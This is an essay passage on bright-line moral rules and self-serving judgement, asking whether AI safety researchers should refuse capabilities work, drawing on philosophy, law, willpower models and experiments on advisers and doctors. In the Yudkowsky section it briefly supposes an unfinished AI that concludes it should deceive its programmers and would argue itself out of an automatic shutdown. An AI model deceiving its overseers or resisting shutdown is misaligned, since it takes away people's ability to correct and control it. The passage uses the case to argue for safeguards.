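Smart thought it irrational to keep a rule when you know that breaking it would be better. Suppose a rule gives the best results 99% of the time, but we have worked out the consequences, have complete faith in our impartiality, and find that this case belongs to the other 1%. Smart called keeping the rule in such a case "superstitious rule-worship". He compared the rule to an almanac that gives sailors their correct position 99% of the time, when a long calculation would always give it. Sailors without time to calculate would sensibly use the almanac, but he thought it would be foolish to do the calculation and still steer by the almanac.

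Smart's condition about impartiality matters because he accepted that someone who suspects himself of bias may do better to keep a moral rule. He compared this person to a sailor who should stick to the almanac if he is likely enough to make a mistake in his own calculation. His example was an unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce. Such a man will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he is more likely to reach the best decision by trusting conventional morality than by calculating. The researcher with the job offer is in much the same position, so Smart could have let her keep the ban.

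Her distrust of her own judgement fully answers Smart's objection only if she cannot tell real exceptions from apparent ones. Suppose ten projects seem to her to deserve an exception and three of them really do. If she can identify those three by some means that her wishes don't affect, refusing them is the mistake Smart described, even if her judgement is generally poor. If she has no such means, she can't tell the three from the other seven, so she has to accept all ten or refuse all ten. Which is better depends on how much good the three would do and how much harm the seven would do.

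Most people are probably somewhere in between. Kunda's results suggest that wishes tip close decisions more easily than obvious ones, so the researcher may recognise an overwhelmingly good project and still misjudge a marginal one. In that case, self-distrust justifies a rule with an exception for overwhelmingly good projects. To justify a rule with no exceptions, she must also think she can't reliably tell an overwhelmingly good project from a marginal one she badly wants.

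### Does the rule collapse into its exceptions?

Even if a rule is useful, its supporters have to explain why they don't add exceptions that would do good. Philosophers usually credit this objection to David Lyons, who developed it in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), though Smart had sketched a version nine years earlier. If stealing would do more good than harm in some case, people who complied with "don't steal, except in cases like this one" would produce better results than people who complied with "don't steal". The same argument applies to every other such case. Once the rule contains every justified exception, it requires the same acts as act consequentialism, and anyone who accepts it might as well adopt the simpler theory.

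Exceptions can also undo a ban on advancing capabilities. Its supporters might begin by exempting work that advances capabilities only slightly as a side effect, then exempt work that a competitor would publish within a month, and finally exempt any work that helps safety more than it speeds up AI. That last exemption makes the others unnecessary, and a researcher who applies it is back to judging case by case.

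Hooker replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we should compare rules by what happens when people learn and accept them, not by what would happen if everyone complied perfectly. Every exception gives people a chance to persuade themselves that it covers what they already want to do. Other people know this and trust them less. Complicated rules are also harder to teach. An earlier edition of the entry, *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), gives an example with numbers. A simple code produces n units of good once people have accepted it, and a more complicated and demanding one produces n + 5. Getting people to accept the codes uses up 1 unit and 7 units respectively, so the simple code does more good overall (n − 1 against n − 2).

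This reply defeats the collapse argument and shows what is wrong with an exemption like the one Soares offered. But it supports a rule with few exceptions rather than none. Under Hooker's own code, people should break other rules when that is the only way to prevent a disaster. Without this exception, he would be open to Smart's charge of rule worship. He denies that it brings back act consequentialism, since it applies only when far more is at stake than in an ordinary choice.

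Hooker's exception for preventing disasters would rarely matter in most occupations. But a safety researcher who thinks AI might cause human extinction could invoke it for almost any project, since even a small chance of preventing extinction is worth a great deal. Her critics could invoke it too, because they want to ban capabilities work to prevent the same disaster. Unless somebody specifies in advance which disasters count and how directly the work must prevent them, Hooker's theory supports a strong presumption against capabilities work but hardly a bright line.

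Even if rule consequentialism avoids collapsing into act consequentialism, critics say it seems arbitrary to justify rules by their results but not judge individual acts the same way, as *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* explains. Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, describes this as a dilemma in which the theory either collapses into act consequentialism or is inconsistent. Hooker answers that a rule consequentialist need not aim above all to maximise the good. She may accept the theory because it fits her convictions about promises, lies and violence better than any other. He concedes that this answer is less convincing for someone who adopted the theory because she cares most about consequences.

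Many effective altruists did start from the view that acts should be judged by their results. For them, it is easier to defend keeping act consequentialism as the standard for which acts are right and using rules to decide what to do. A person can consistently want the best results and choose the method most likely to produce them.

### Yudkowsky's argument from corrupted judgement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought this position into AI safety. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he describes people as running on "corrupted hardware". His main example is power. Revolutionaries sincerely believe that they are morally better than the rulers they overthrow, and then power corrupts them too, although they never planned it. Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved this way because ancestors who did the same left more descendants.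 Taken together with its companion, *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes sincerely believe that an act will benefit others when it will mainly benefit themselves.
2. The faculty that produces this belief is the one they would use to check it, and its mistakes look to them like plain facts.
3. For some kinds of act, such as seizing power or robbing banks for a good cause, a person who sees a sound case for an exception is therefore more likely to be corrupted than to be right.
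4. She can't solve the problem by allowing for her bias, because she would use the same faculty to decide how much to allow.
5. Someone who acts on every apparent exception of this kind will therefore do more harm in the long run than someone who refuses them all.
6. Anyone who cares about results should refuse such acts, even when the case for an exception looks sound.

Yudkowsky regards following such a rule as consequentialism applied to one's own thinking. He would not impose the same rule on a society of artificial minds that made well-calibrated estimates, so it is part of how he thinks humans should make decisions, not part of what he thinks makes an act right. If a rule forbids cheating to seize power when it *seems* to benefit the tribe, people will answer that in their case it really does. He therefore prefers to forbid it "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe",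 although that sounds absurd. The equivalent for a safety researcher would be a rule against advancing capabilities for the sake of safety, even when doing so would make the world safer.

Smart would probably have objected to step 4. He asked what reason could remain for keeping a rule once we have taken our own fallibility and bias into account. Yudkowsky considers the same objection in *Ethical Injunctions* and asks why anyone should think that reasoning about one's own reasoning is immune to corruption. He draws a comparison with an unfinished AI that has a built-in rule to shut down if it ever concludes that it should deceive its programmers. Reaching that conclusion probably means that its goals are faulty. If the AI reconsidered the shutdown, it would rely on those same goals and probably decide against it, so the shutdown has to be automatic.

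The lawsuit experiments support step 4 only in part. Telling participants about the bias did not help, as Yudkowsky would expect, but making them write down the weaknesses of their own case did. Step 4 is therefore too strong, since some ways of allowing for bias evidently work, but people shouldn't rely on just knowing about the bias.

Step 3 is harder to apply to AI research. Yudkowsky appeals to the historical record of people who convinced themselves that murder or taking power would serve the common good. Nobody has compiled a comparable record of safety researchers who advanced capabilities for the sake of safety. The experiments show that having a stake in a question shifts people's judgement, but a biased researcher could still be right most of the time if most of the projects she considers are good.

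Yudkowsky's other reason for such rules doesn't depend on selfishness. Some kinds of act occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered, and she may get away with them several times first. He calls these black swan bets, and his main example is self-deception. Someone can take comfort in a false belief for years, then find a lump and pray instead of going to a doctor. Advancing capabilities could be such a bet, since nobody can foresee everything people will do with a new training method. But leaving a dangerous technology to less careful people could be one too.

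He also noticed that people who argue for changing their moral rules always want to relax them. Someone honestly correcting mistakes would sometimes find that a rule had been too weak. A safety researcher could check herself by asking how often reconsidering her principles has led her to refuse work she would previously have accepted.

Yudkowsky himself stopped short of a rule without exceptions, doubting that he could endorse an injunction that holds whatever a person believes. He considered the Norwegian saboteurs who sank the ferry *Hydro* during the Second World War to destroy heavy water that Germany needed for its atomic research. A watchman had found them aboard and agreed to overlook them, but they decided not to warn him in case it endangered the mission. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thought that Germany very likely would not have built a bomb anyway, but he could not bring himself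 to criticise the saboteurs.

### Does the argument forbid too much?

Even if people can't trust their judgement about acts that benefit them, it would be a bad argument to conclude that they should refuse every such act. The researcher could then not take a job at a nonprofit, ask for a raise or buy lunch, since each of these benefits her and she might be underestimating the harm to others.

Yudkowsky also imagines minds with the opposite bias, which overestimate the harm that their self-interested acts do to others. They would need a rule in favour of helping themselves even when it seemed harmful, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using somebody else's oxygen. The right rule therefore depends on the direction of a mind's bias. He accepts that the rule for humans can lead to worse results, since a cautious person will sometimes not steal a loaf of bread that would have helped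 her more than the theft would have hurt the merchant.

Steps 1 and 2 apply to buying lunch, but steps 3 and 5 do not. People who think their lunch does no serious harm are almost always right, and when they are wrong the harm is small. The argument supports banning a kind of act only if apparent exceptions are usually false or occasionally disastrous, and if refusing them does little harm by comparison. Someone can ban murder, theft and coups for Yudkowsky's reasons without having to ban buying lunch, because only the first three meet these conditions.

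With these conditions the argument no longer proves too much, but it can't establish by itself that capabilities work, like theft, calls for a rule without exceptions. High pay and exciting problems don't justify such a rule, because theoretical alignment research can also be enjoyable and bring status. Someone who wants to ban one and allow the other has to show that mistakes about capabilities are more common or do far more damage, and that refusing the work does little harm. Although deciding not to rob a bank leaves the world much as it was, refusing work that safety depends on may make the world less safe.

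### Rules that other people have stopped following

Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with whether people can trust their own judgement. Scott Alexander gives coordination as a second reason for such rules. In *What Deontological Bars?*, he looked for a more general test of when a rule should hold even when breaking it seems to do good.

Alexander starts from the idea that you should act as if everyone would do the same. This correctly forbids assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army, since a world without armies would have no wars. He next tries a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. This lets Ukraine keep its army, because other countries have theirs. But he thinks he should not exaggerate the merits of a good charity on his blog, and this rule would let him, because nobody can claim that a norm against mild online misinformation is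 working.

He settles on a more demanding version, which says you should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so far that following it would let your enemy take advantage of your cooperation. This version permits having an army but rules out exaggerating on his blog, because he won't automatically lose if other bloggers exaggerate and he doesn't.

Alexander wanted the test to settle a dispute within AI safety. Some people want to help the least irresponsible companies win the race, while others want to pause or ban AI research, which may require slogans, influencers and alliances with politicians they would otherwise avoid. Each side worries that the other is breaking a deontological bar, but he concludes that neither is. He accepts the campaigners' methods because mass politics is nearly universal and he thinks they are nowhere near as bad as the worst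 political movements. He accepts support for the companies because the norm against it is already broken.

His conclusion about the companies fits his earlier test better than the more demanding one he settled on. Many bloggers exaggerate too, and he still thinks he shouldn't. Under the more demanding test, someone who supports an AI company must also show that careless companies would gain a decisive advantage if careful people stayed away. Many employees believe this, and it may be true. But anyone with an offer from such a company has a motive to believe it, so the test brings back the problem that a fixed rule should avoid.

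Alexander sees a similar danger in asking whether a norm still functions, because some people are eager for any sign that a norm has died so that they can ignore it. He thinks the recent attempts to assassinate Donald Trump don't justify retaliation, but he is sure that some paranoid person thinks they do. He is also unsure how much someone must lose before the exception applies. If he lost 10% of his subscriptions by being honest, he thinks he would still have to be honest, but he can't name a figure at which he would be free to stop.

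Rule consequentialists have faced the same problem. As Hooker reports, Lyons objected that their theory can unfairly require a person to make sacrifices for a rule that others ignore, even when this achieves nothing. Derek Parfit answered a later version of the objection by saying that the best rules would include one against sacrifices that do no good at all. That would release few safety researchers from a rule against advancing capabilities, because one person's refusal may still do a little good. Conjecture replied to Christiano that small accelerations add up.

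### Should the rule depend on what a person believes?

The reply to Alexander, *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, applies the bar to workers who believe their company is likely to cause great harm. It notes that few people would object to supporting a company that used AI only to help puppies. The bar binds anyone who holds the belief, even if she doesn't think her conduct is forbidden. A critic who thinks an employee is wrong about the danger should tell her so, rather than accuse her of breaking a bar that applies only to people who share the critic's view.

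The author defends this with everyday rules. A guest breaks the rules of the house by smashing a glass deliberately, but not by dropping one accidentally. A commenter objected that a prohibition such as "thou shalt not kill" is strong because it is short, and that qualifications about belief and justification would make it almost useless for coordinating a community. The author replied that people already read "kill" as something like "murder", since they drive cars despite the risk of killing somebody.

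Many prohibitions depend on intention. That works for a guest who smashes a glass on purpose, because she knows what she is doing and is unlikely to convince herself otherwise. But whether an AI company will cause great harm is a forecast, which wishes can distort. A rule against intentionally causing great harm would therefore restrain employees who see the danger clearly but not those who have explained it away.

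A researcher could try a rule that still depends on her beliefs, but only on what she thought of the company before it offered her a job. She would then be like the advisers who judged the products before they heard about the commission. This would not help if she had been hoping for the offer for years. It would also stop her from taking account of anything she learned about the company afterwards.

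The commenter who wanted rules to apply across many states of belief suggested another way to handle a change of mind. People who follow the same rule form a kind of coalition, and someone whose beliefs have changed enough should leave it before she goes back to deciding by consequences. A researcher who came to think that a company was safe would then tell her colleagues that she no longer accepted the ban, instead of deciding that it had never covered her project. She might still be rationalising, but her colleagues would know she had changed her position and could ask her why.

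## When does a fixed rule beat biased judgement?

Legal scholars have long debated whether to govern people by rules or by standards. A rule specifies in advance which acts are forbidden, while a standard sets an aim, such as driving safely, and someone must judge whether a particular act meets it. A ban on advancing capabilities is a rule, and "take only work that does more good than harm" is a standard. People make mistakes under both, so the choice depends on which mistakes are worse.

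### Two kinds of mistake

Legislators set a minimum driving age of sixteen to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive carefully and some adults drive carelessly. The rule is *over-inclusive* because it forbids harmless cases, and *under-inclusive* because it allows harmful ones. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer uses this example in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). He thinks people have a rule only if they follow it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. If the police let careful fifteen-year-olds drive, they would be treating the age limit as a rule of thumb.

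A standard avoids this problem, but the people who apply it also make mistakes. Schauer points out that officials who are free to correct a rule's silly results will sometimes misjudge what is silly. He asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes ten. The rule's six mistakes may be more embarrassing because anyone can see they are wrong. Like Hooker in his example of the 1,000 acts, Schauer also counts how much harm each mistake does.

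One of Schauer's examples is a police officer who is sure that tapping a suspect's phone without a court order would prevent serious crimes. He grants that she may be right, but is reluctant to let her decide that the rule doesn't apply. He adds that when officials reconsider the limits on their own role, they usually decide in favour of more power. Yudkowsky made a similar observation about people who reconsider their moral rules and always want to relax them.

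The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow was more interested in the cost of information. His *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to interpret each time somebody applies them. He distinguishes the two only by whether their content is set before or after people act. In an example from his *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), a rule might list the chemicals that nobody may release into the water supply, whereas a standard forbids releasing "hazardous substances" and lets a court decide afterwards what was hazardous. A rule can therefore be very detailed. Tax codes, for example, make far more distinctions than a jury would if asked how much tax a person ought to pay.

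A ban on advancing capabilities could likewise list many permitted research topics and still be a rule, as long as the list was complete before the researcher received her offer. Kaplow's point about timing fits the lawsuit experiment, although he was not writing about bias. People in that experiment were more impartial if they read the evidence before they knew which side they were on.

Kaplow also argues that when it is expensive to learn how the law treats an act, people with little to gain from the act give it up, and people with a lot to gain go ahead without finding out. If safety researchers had to estimate the capabilities externality of every project, the ones who most wanted to do a project might be the least likely to make the estimate.

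### A model of biased judgement

An invented model with illustrative numbers shows what the choice between a fixed rule and biased judgement depends on. Suppose a researcher considers many projects that the rule would forbid. Each has a true value V, which is positive if the project does more good than harm. These values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation 1, so value is measured in units of the typical spread between projects. The researcher's bias adds a constant b to her estimate of each project's value, so she sees V + b instead of V and accepts the project whenever V + b is above zero.

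If she follows the rule, she refuses everything and the result is 0. If she uses her judgement, she accepts every project with V above −b, and the average result per project, counting refusals as 0, is

m·Φ(m + b) + φ(m + b)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x, and φ(x) is the height of its bell curve at x. The first term is the average value of all the projects multiplied by the share she accepts. The second is what she gains by choosing among them instead of accepting at random.

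When m = −1, only 16% of projects do good and the rest do harm. With no bias, she accepts only the good ones, and her judgement yields +0.08 per project. At b = 0.7 she accepts 38% of projects, and the harm from the bad ones cancels the benefit of the good ones, so her judgement does no better than the rule. At b = 1 she accepts half of all projects, and her judgement yields −0.10 per project. The rule is now better, although it still makes her refuse every project that would have done good.

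The result changes if the projects are neither good nor bad on average (m = 0). Unbiased judgement then yields +0.40. A bias of 1 reduces this to +0.24 and a bias of 2 reduces it to +0.05, but no constant bias makes it negative. A constant bias makes every project look better by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Even at b = 2, when she accepts almost 98% of projects, the few she refuses are the worst ones. The projects she accepts are therefore always better, on average, than the full set. With a constant bias, the rule can beat her judgement only if the work it forbids is harmful on average.

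| Average value of the projects (m) | Share that do good | Bias above which the rule is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| −0.1 | 46% | 1.8 |
| −0.5 | 31% | 1.0 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.7 |
| −2 | 2% | 0.4 |

Supporters of the rule have to show both that safety researchers are biased and that the forbidden work does more harm than good on average, which is disputed for capabilities-adjacent work. Nobody has measured the size of the bias or the average effect of the forbidden work for AI research. That average depends partly on where the line is, since the projects forbidden by a rule against deliberately pushing the frontier are presumably worse on average than those forbidden by an employment rule. A wide rule is easier to check, but it may forbid so much good work that even badly biased judgement would do better.

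The model also assumes that the researcher can't correct for her bias. If she knew that b was 1, she could subtract 1 from every estimate and do better than the rule. But in the lawsuit experiments, people who learned about the bias didn't correct for it.

### Honest mistakes

Real estimates are also uncertain, which can justify the rule even without bias. Suppose the researcher is unbiased, but her estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2, making her typical error twice as large as the typical difference between projects. If m = 0, her judgement still yields +0.18. If m = −1 and she accepts everything that looks positive, it yields −0.17, which is worse than with a bias of 1 and no random error. Harmful projects then greatly outnumber good ones, so many that look good to her are harmful ones she has overrated.

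She could avoid most of this by remembering that projects of this kind are usually harmful and accepting one only if its apparent value is above 4, which happens about 1% of the time with these numbers. Even if she did this perfectly, she would gain only about 0.002 per project over refusing everything. She therefore loses almost nothing by following the rule if the work is usually harmful and she can hardly tell which projects are the exceptions. A safety researcher might find this argument easier to accept because one can make it without accusing anyone of rationalising. But it depends on the work being harmful on average, just as the argument from constant bias does.

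### When the worst projects are the most attractive

A constant bias makes a researcher overrate every project by the same amount, whether it is dull and harmless or exciting and dangerous. Real bias may not be constant, because a large gain in capabilities can make a project more dangerous and also bring the researcher more pay, status and excitement. The researcher will then overrate the worst projects the most.

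Suppose m = 0 and b = 0, so that the projects are neutral on average and she is right about them on average. Her errors again have a standard deviation of 2, but now they have a covariance of −1.5 with V. This means that for every unit by which a project is worse, she overrates it by another 1.5 units on average, so it looks half a unit better to her. What she sees has a variance of 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 and a covariance of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 with the true value. Her judgement yields

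(−0.5 ÷ √2) × φ(0) = −0.14

so the rule is better, although the forbidden work isn't harmful on average. She would also do better by tossing a coin, which would yield 0, and better still by accepting only the projects that look bad to her. Somebody who merely checked whether she was too optimistic overall would find nothing wrong.

This exception requires a very strong bias. If the covariance were −0.5, so that she still overrated bad projects but by less, her judgement would yield +0.10. With neutral projects and no average bias, her judgement does worse than the rule only if the covariance is below −1, meaning that projects look better to her as they get worse. That seems unlikely across all research, since most people can tell that a disastrous project is worse than a harmless one. It is more plausible for a narrow class of projects, such as very exciting new training methods whose harm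 comes years later from unforeseen uses. Yudkowsky's black swan bets would also belong in this class.

### Projects that slip past the rule

In the model so far, a researcher who adopts the rule refuses every project it forbids. In practice she may find a way to describe some of them as permitted, and then judge them with the same bias as before. In the case with m = −1 and b = 1, judgement yields −0.10, a loss the rule prevents if she follows it fully. If she treats a random 30% of the forbidden projects as permitted, the result is 0.3 × −0.10 = −0.03, so the rule prevents only 70% of the loss. If she does this with every forbidden project, the rule gives no protection, and other people may trust her more than they should because she claims to follow it.

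The projects that get past the rule are unlikely to be random, however, because a researcher will try hardest to relabel the ones she wants most. Suppose she relabels only the most attractive 30% of the projects she would have accepted without the rule. If her bias is the same for every project, these are also the best ones. In the example they are all good, so the effort of finding an excuse filters out the bad projects, and the leaky rule yields +0.08, almost as much as unbiased judgement.

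If the most attractive projects are also the worst, relabelling them lets through the ones that do the most damage. In the example with a covariance of −1.5, relabelling the most attractive 30% brings back 58% of the harm that the rule was supposed to prevent. Vague wording is therefore most dangerous when the case for having the rule is strongest.

### How can a rule hold the person who made it?

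A law can restrain a police officer because other people made it and can punish her. Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) defends rules as a way of dividing power among decision-makers. He says in the shorter work that rules have little or no role when one person both makes and applies them. A researcher who bans herself from capabilities work can lift the ban whenever she likes. Yet Schauer also thinks someone can reasonably bar herself in advance from making certain calculations, because she might underestimate how likely she is to get them wrong.

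A researcher who distrusts her judgement about capabilities work has reason to adopt a ban on it before an offer arrives, but she will seem to have reason to break the ban afterwards. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argues in *The deceptive nature of rules* that rules work best when people understand them in a way that isn't quite true. A researcher who believes that capabilities work is always wrong will probably find the ban easier to keep than one who remembers adopting it only because she distrusts her judgement. But the first researcher's belief is false if some of the work does good.

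Research on temptation gives another answer. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that the value people place on a reward rises steeply as it gets close, which leads them to reverse their preferences. For example, suppose a person divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A reward of 50 in five days is then worth 8.3 today, and a reward of 100 in ten days is worth 9.1, so she plans to wait for the larger one. Five days later, the smaller reward is available immediately and worth 50, while the larger is worth only 16.7, so she takes the smaller. Ainslie (2001), in *Breakdown of will*, therefore describes a person as a population of competing interests that bargain with one another over time. This gives Schauer's separate decision-makers a counterpart within one person, since a researcher who makes the ban in January wants something different when she receives an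 offer in June.

On Ainslie's account, the bargain can hold because people use their present choices to predict their future ones. If a man who has given up drinking accepts one drink, he loses more than a day of sobriety, because he now has reason to expect that he will accept the next one too.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). They assume that people don't know how strong their willpower is and can't accurately remember how strong past temptations felt. They do remember some of what they did, and use it to work out what kind of person they are. Someone who remembers giving in yesterday may conclude that she is weak-willed and not even try today. The fear of reaching this conclusion can make a weak-willed person resist, provided that

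net cost of resisting now ≤ δ × λ × (V₊ − V₋)

where δ is how much she cares about the next period, λ is the chance that she will remember a lapse, and V₊ and V₋ are the values of her future with and without her confidence in herself. A sharp line increases λ. If the researcher's rule is to avoid "too much" capabilities work, she can take the job with the frontier company and never notice that she broke it. If her rule is to take no salary from a frontier company, every payslip is a reminder.

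The direct evidence for precedents is thin but encouraging. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Kirby and Guastello, who first found pairs of payments for which each participant preferred the smaller sum today to a larger one in six days. They then told participants that the same choice would come up four more times over the next 40 days, and that they could choose differently each time. This alone led 33% to switch to the larger, later payment. In another group, the experimenters suggested that the present choice was the best sign of future ones, and 46% switched, though the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. When participants had to make a single choice for all five occasions, 84% switched. People did treat their choices as precedents, but many more chose to wait when they couldn't change their choice later.

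The results come from small payments over a few weeks, and job offers from frontier companies are much rarer. If a researcher gets an offer every few years, her choice can affect few future offers. The theory therefore supports rules about projects, which she chooses several times a year, more than rules about employers.

A bigger difficulty is that temptation and motivated reasoning are different problems. Someone who has given up drinking usually knows he shouldn't have the drink, but a researcher who talks herself into a project thinks she should do it, so she may see breaking the rule as evidence of good judgement instead of weakness. A bright line gives her only one fact she can't easily dispute: she said she would never do this and then did. Whether this worries her depends on how she interprets her excuse.

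### Excuses and excessive rigidity

Bénabou and Tirole deal with excuses in a second version of their model, in which resisting temptation is sometimes unusually hard. For example, somebody who has resolved to work every evening may occasionally be ill. Under a flexible rule, she works except when she is ill, while under a bright-line rule she treats any evening off as a sign of weak will, whatever the reason. The flexible rule is often best if she can keep it, because she maintains self-control and can still take an evening off when she needs one.

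A person with enough confidence in her willpower can follow the flexible rule if she can later tell a real excuse from an invented one. If she can't, the rule breaks down, because she could claim to have been ill on any evening and would have no reason to believe herself afterwards. In the model, she then loses some self-control on ordinary evenings, is too strict with herself when she really is ill, or both.

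Nobody can check the safety researcher's excuses, since she will probably never learn what difference her project made. If the model applies to her, a rule such as "no capabilities work unless it clearly helps safety" will be hard to keep, and a rule without that exception may do better. This is a theoretical result about willpower, and no experiment has tested it on research decisions.

The same model can support a rule never to look for excuses. When people can easily invent plausible excuses, they may do better to treat time spent looking for one as a sign that no good excuse exists. By this standard, her week of thought and the four good reasons it produced should have worried the researcher in the opening example. But if she never looked for exceptions, she would also miss the real ones.

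Personal rules can become too rigid even for the person who adopts them. Bénabou and Tirole show that people may be so afraid of appearing weak to themselves that they treat every decision as a test, even when little is at stake or giving in would be sensible. They use this to explain misers who never enjoy their money and people who can't stop working. A safety researcher might similarly refuse to tell a frontier company about a dangerous fault in its model because fixing it would also make the model more useful. In the worst case, a rule makes strong-willed people restrain themselves far too much and fails to restrain weak-willed people at all.

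The model predicts that this rigidity is more likely when people have little confidence in themselves and can't check their excuses. Unfortunately, these are also the main reasons a safety researcher would want a bright-line rule. She may be able to limit the damage by applying the rule only to a few clearly described kinds of work, so that she doesn't see every small favour to a colleague as a test of her character.

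People may also abandon a strict rule after breaking it once. Bénabou and Tirole cite the psychologist Roy Baumeister and two colleagues, who found that campaigns demanding total abstinence, such as "Just Say No", often backfire because people who break the rule once lose faith in their ability to keep it. A researcher who has sworn never to advance capabilities, and then learns that one of her safety papers helped a company train a better model, may decide that she has failed and stop trying.

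## Do fixed prohibitions reduce self-serving judgement in other fields?

The closest evidence on whether people who adopt a fixed rule judge less selfishly comes from experiments with paid advisers, and from hospitals and medical schools that restricted doctors' dealings with drug companies. Models of willpower can show only how such a rule might help.

### Advisers who choose not to know their own incentive

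People who expect a reward to distort their judgement may want to protect themselves before they learn what the reward is. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, tested this in experiments with 9,323 advisers, who each recommended one of two products to a client who knew nothing about them. Product A gave the client a 60% chance of $2. Product B gave an 80% chance of $2 if its quality was high and a 40% chance if it was low, and a coin toss decided the quality. The adviser saw one random draw from product B as a clue to its quality. In most versions, she earned 15 cents if she recommended the product that the experimenters had picked for her.

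The experimenters first set the order of information themselves, with 299 advisers. When the commission conflicted with the clue, 79% of those who learned about the commission first recommended the product that paid the commission, compared with 62% of those who saw the clue first. When there was no conflict, the order made no real difference. This fits the earlier commission experiment, *Bribing the Self*. In a further test, advisers who saw the clue and the commission on the same screen behaved much like those who learned about the commission first. The clue seems to have helped only if people could absorb it before they knew what they stood to gain, whereas a job offer usually describes the project and the salary together.

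Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then let advisers choose whether to see the clue or the commission first. When the choice was free, 45% of ordinary online participants chose to see the clue first, as did 55% of a group of 712 who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. To test how strongly advisers preferred each order, the experimenters charged some of them 5 cents, a third of the commission, for one order or the other. Of those charged for seeing the clue first, 30% paid to protect their judgement in this way, while 41% of those charged for seeing the commission first paid to keep their judgement flexible.

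Among those who bound themselves by choosing to see the clue first, 41% of the ordinary participants and 53% of the professionals said they wanted to limit bias. One adviser wanted to learn the commission afterwards "so that I wasn't tempted to make a decision out of greed". Among those who chose to see the commission first, only 5% of ordinary participants and 7% of professionals gave limiting bias as their reason.

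In a separate task, 55% of the people who had chosen to get the clue first also chose not to learn their commission until they had given their advice, compared with under a third of the others.

These results qualify the finding by Pronin and her colleagues that people are blind to their own biases, since some people do foresee that a reward will affect them. But advisers who made more selfish choices in another task were more likely to want to see the commission first, so a voluntary rule would tend to attract conscientious people and miss those who most need it.

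Even advisers who wanted to be impartial apparently needed the protection of seeing the clue before the commission. A computer overrode advisers' choice of order a quarter of the time. Among those who chose to see the clue first, the ones who got their choice were 9 percentage points less likely to recommend the product that paid them than the ones who had to see the commission first. When advisers got the order they wanted, those who chose the clue first and those who chose the commission first differed by almost 20 points in how often they gave self-serving advice. The difference disappeared when the computer overrode their choice.

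It also matters who designs the procedure. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked 498 other people to choose the order in which an adviser would see the information. When they would earn money if the adviser recommended the product with the commission, 58% chose to reveal the commission first, compared with 44% when they would earn money if the adviser gave the client the best advice. A company that profits from its safety researchers' approval may not be the right body to design their review procedure.

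The commissions were tiny and each session took only a few minutes. The experimenters also ran versions with stakes 10 and 100 times as high and found no significant change in the effect, but only 385 people took part in those. More importantly, nobody in the experiment followed a prohibition. Every adviser was free to recommend either product, and most of those who saw the clue first still recommended the one that paid them when the clue favoured the other. The results give a safety researcher a good reason to decide what she thinks of a kind of work before anyone offers her a job doing it, but they don't show that she should then refuse to reconsider.

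Saccardo and Serra-Garcia registered the plans for most of their experiments in advance and published their data. These precautions matter because the wider research on dishonesty has serious problems. Other researchers have failed to reproduce some of its well-known findings, and journals have retracted papers over fabricated data. A promising result on pledges or moral reminders from that research is therefore a poor basis for a safety researcher's plans.

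### Gifts and sales visits in medicine

Drug companies have long sent sales representatives to doctors with meals, gifts and information about new products. In a survey by Steinman and colleagues, *Of principles and pens* (2001), 105 of the 117 junior doctors in one residency programme described their attitudes to these promotions. Of those who answered, 61% said that promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed that other doctors were equally unaffected. Some of the 61% may have been right about themselves, but it is unlikely that so many were exceptions.

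Their principles didn't restrain them much either. Thirteen of the doctors thought it wrong to accept lunches at conferences and eighteen thought it wrong to accept pens, and all of them had accepted the gift they disapproved of. Still, more than two thirds agreed that a medical institution could properly have rules about dealings with industry, so many who thought themselves immune were evidently willing to live under such rules.

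Some institutions have made such rules very strict. According to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, the University of California, Davis, forbids its medical staff to accept anything from drug salesmen, including samples, pens, mugs and meals. The rule bans more than it needs to, since few doctors would change a prescription for a mug, but nobody has to decide how large a gift must be before it affects them.

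*Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing of newly marketed psychotropic medications* (King, Essick and colleagues, 2013) examined whether gift restrictions during training affected what doctors prescribed later. The study covered 14 American medical schools that had restricted gifts by 2004. It compared graduates who had studied under the restrictions with earlier graduates of the same schools, and used matched doctors from other schools to allow for changes over time. The outcome was how often the 8,602 doctors in the sample prescribed three new psychiatric drugs instead of older alternatives in 2008 and 2009.

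Ross and Ryan (2013) reported in *The Influence of Medical School Gift Restrictions on Doctors' Prescription Decisions* that doctors who had trained under a restriction were about three-quarters less likely to prescribe one of the drugs, paliperidone, and more than 50% less likely to prescribe another, lisdexamfetamine. King and her colleagues found no such reduction for the third drug. The effect was larger among doctors who had spent longer under a restriction or had trained under a stricter one, as one would expect if the restrictions were responsible. According to Medical Economics, King and her colleagues still called their results "early preliminary evidence". In a less encouraging survey of residents, any protection from their medical schools' policies no longer showed in their behaviour, perhaps because habits learned under a rule fade in a workplace that doesn't share it.

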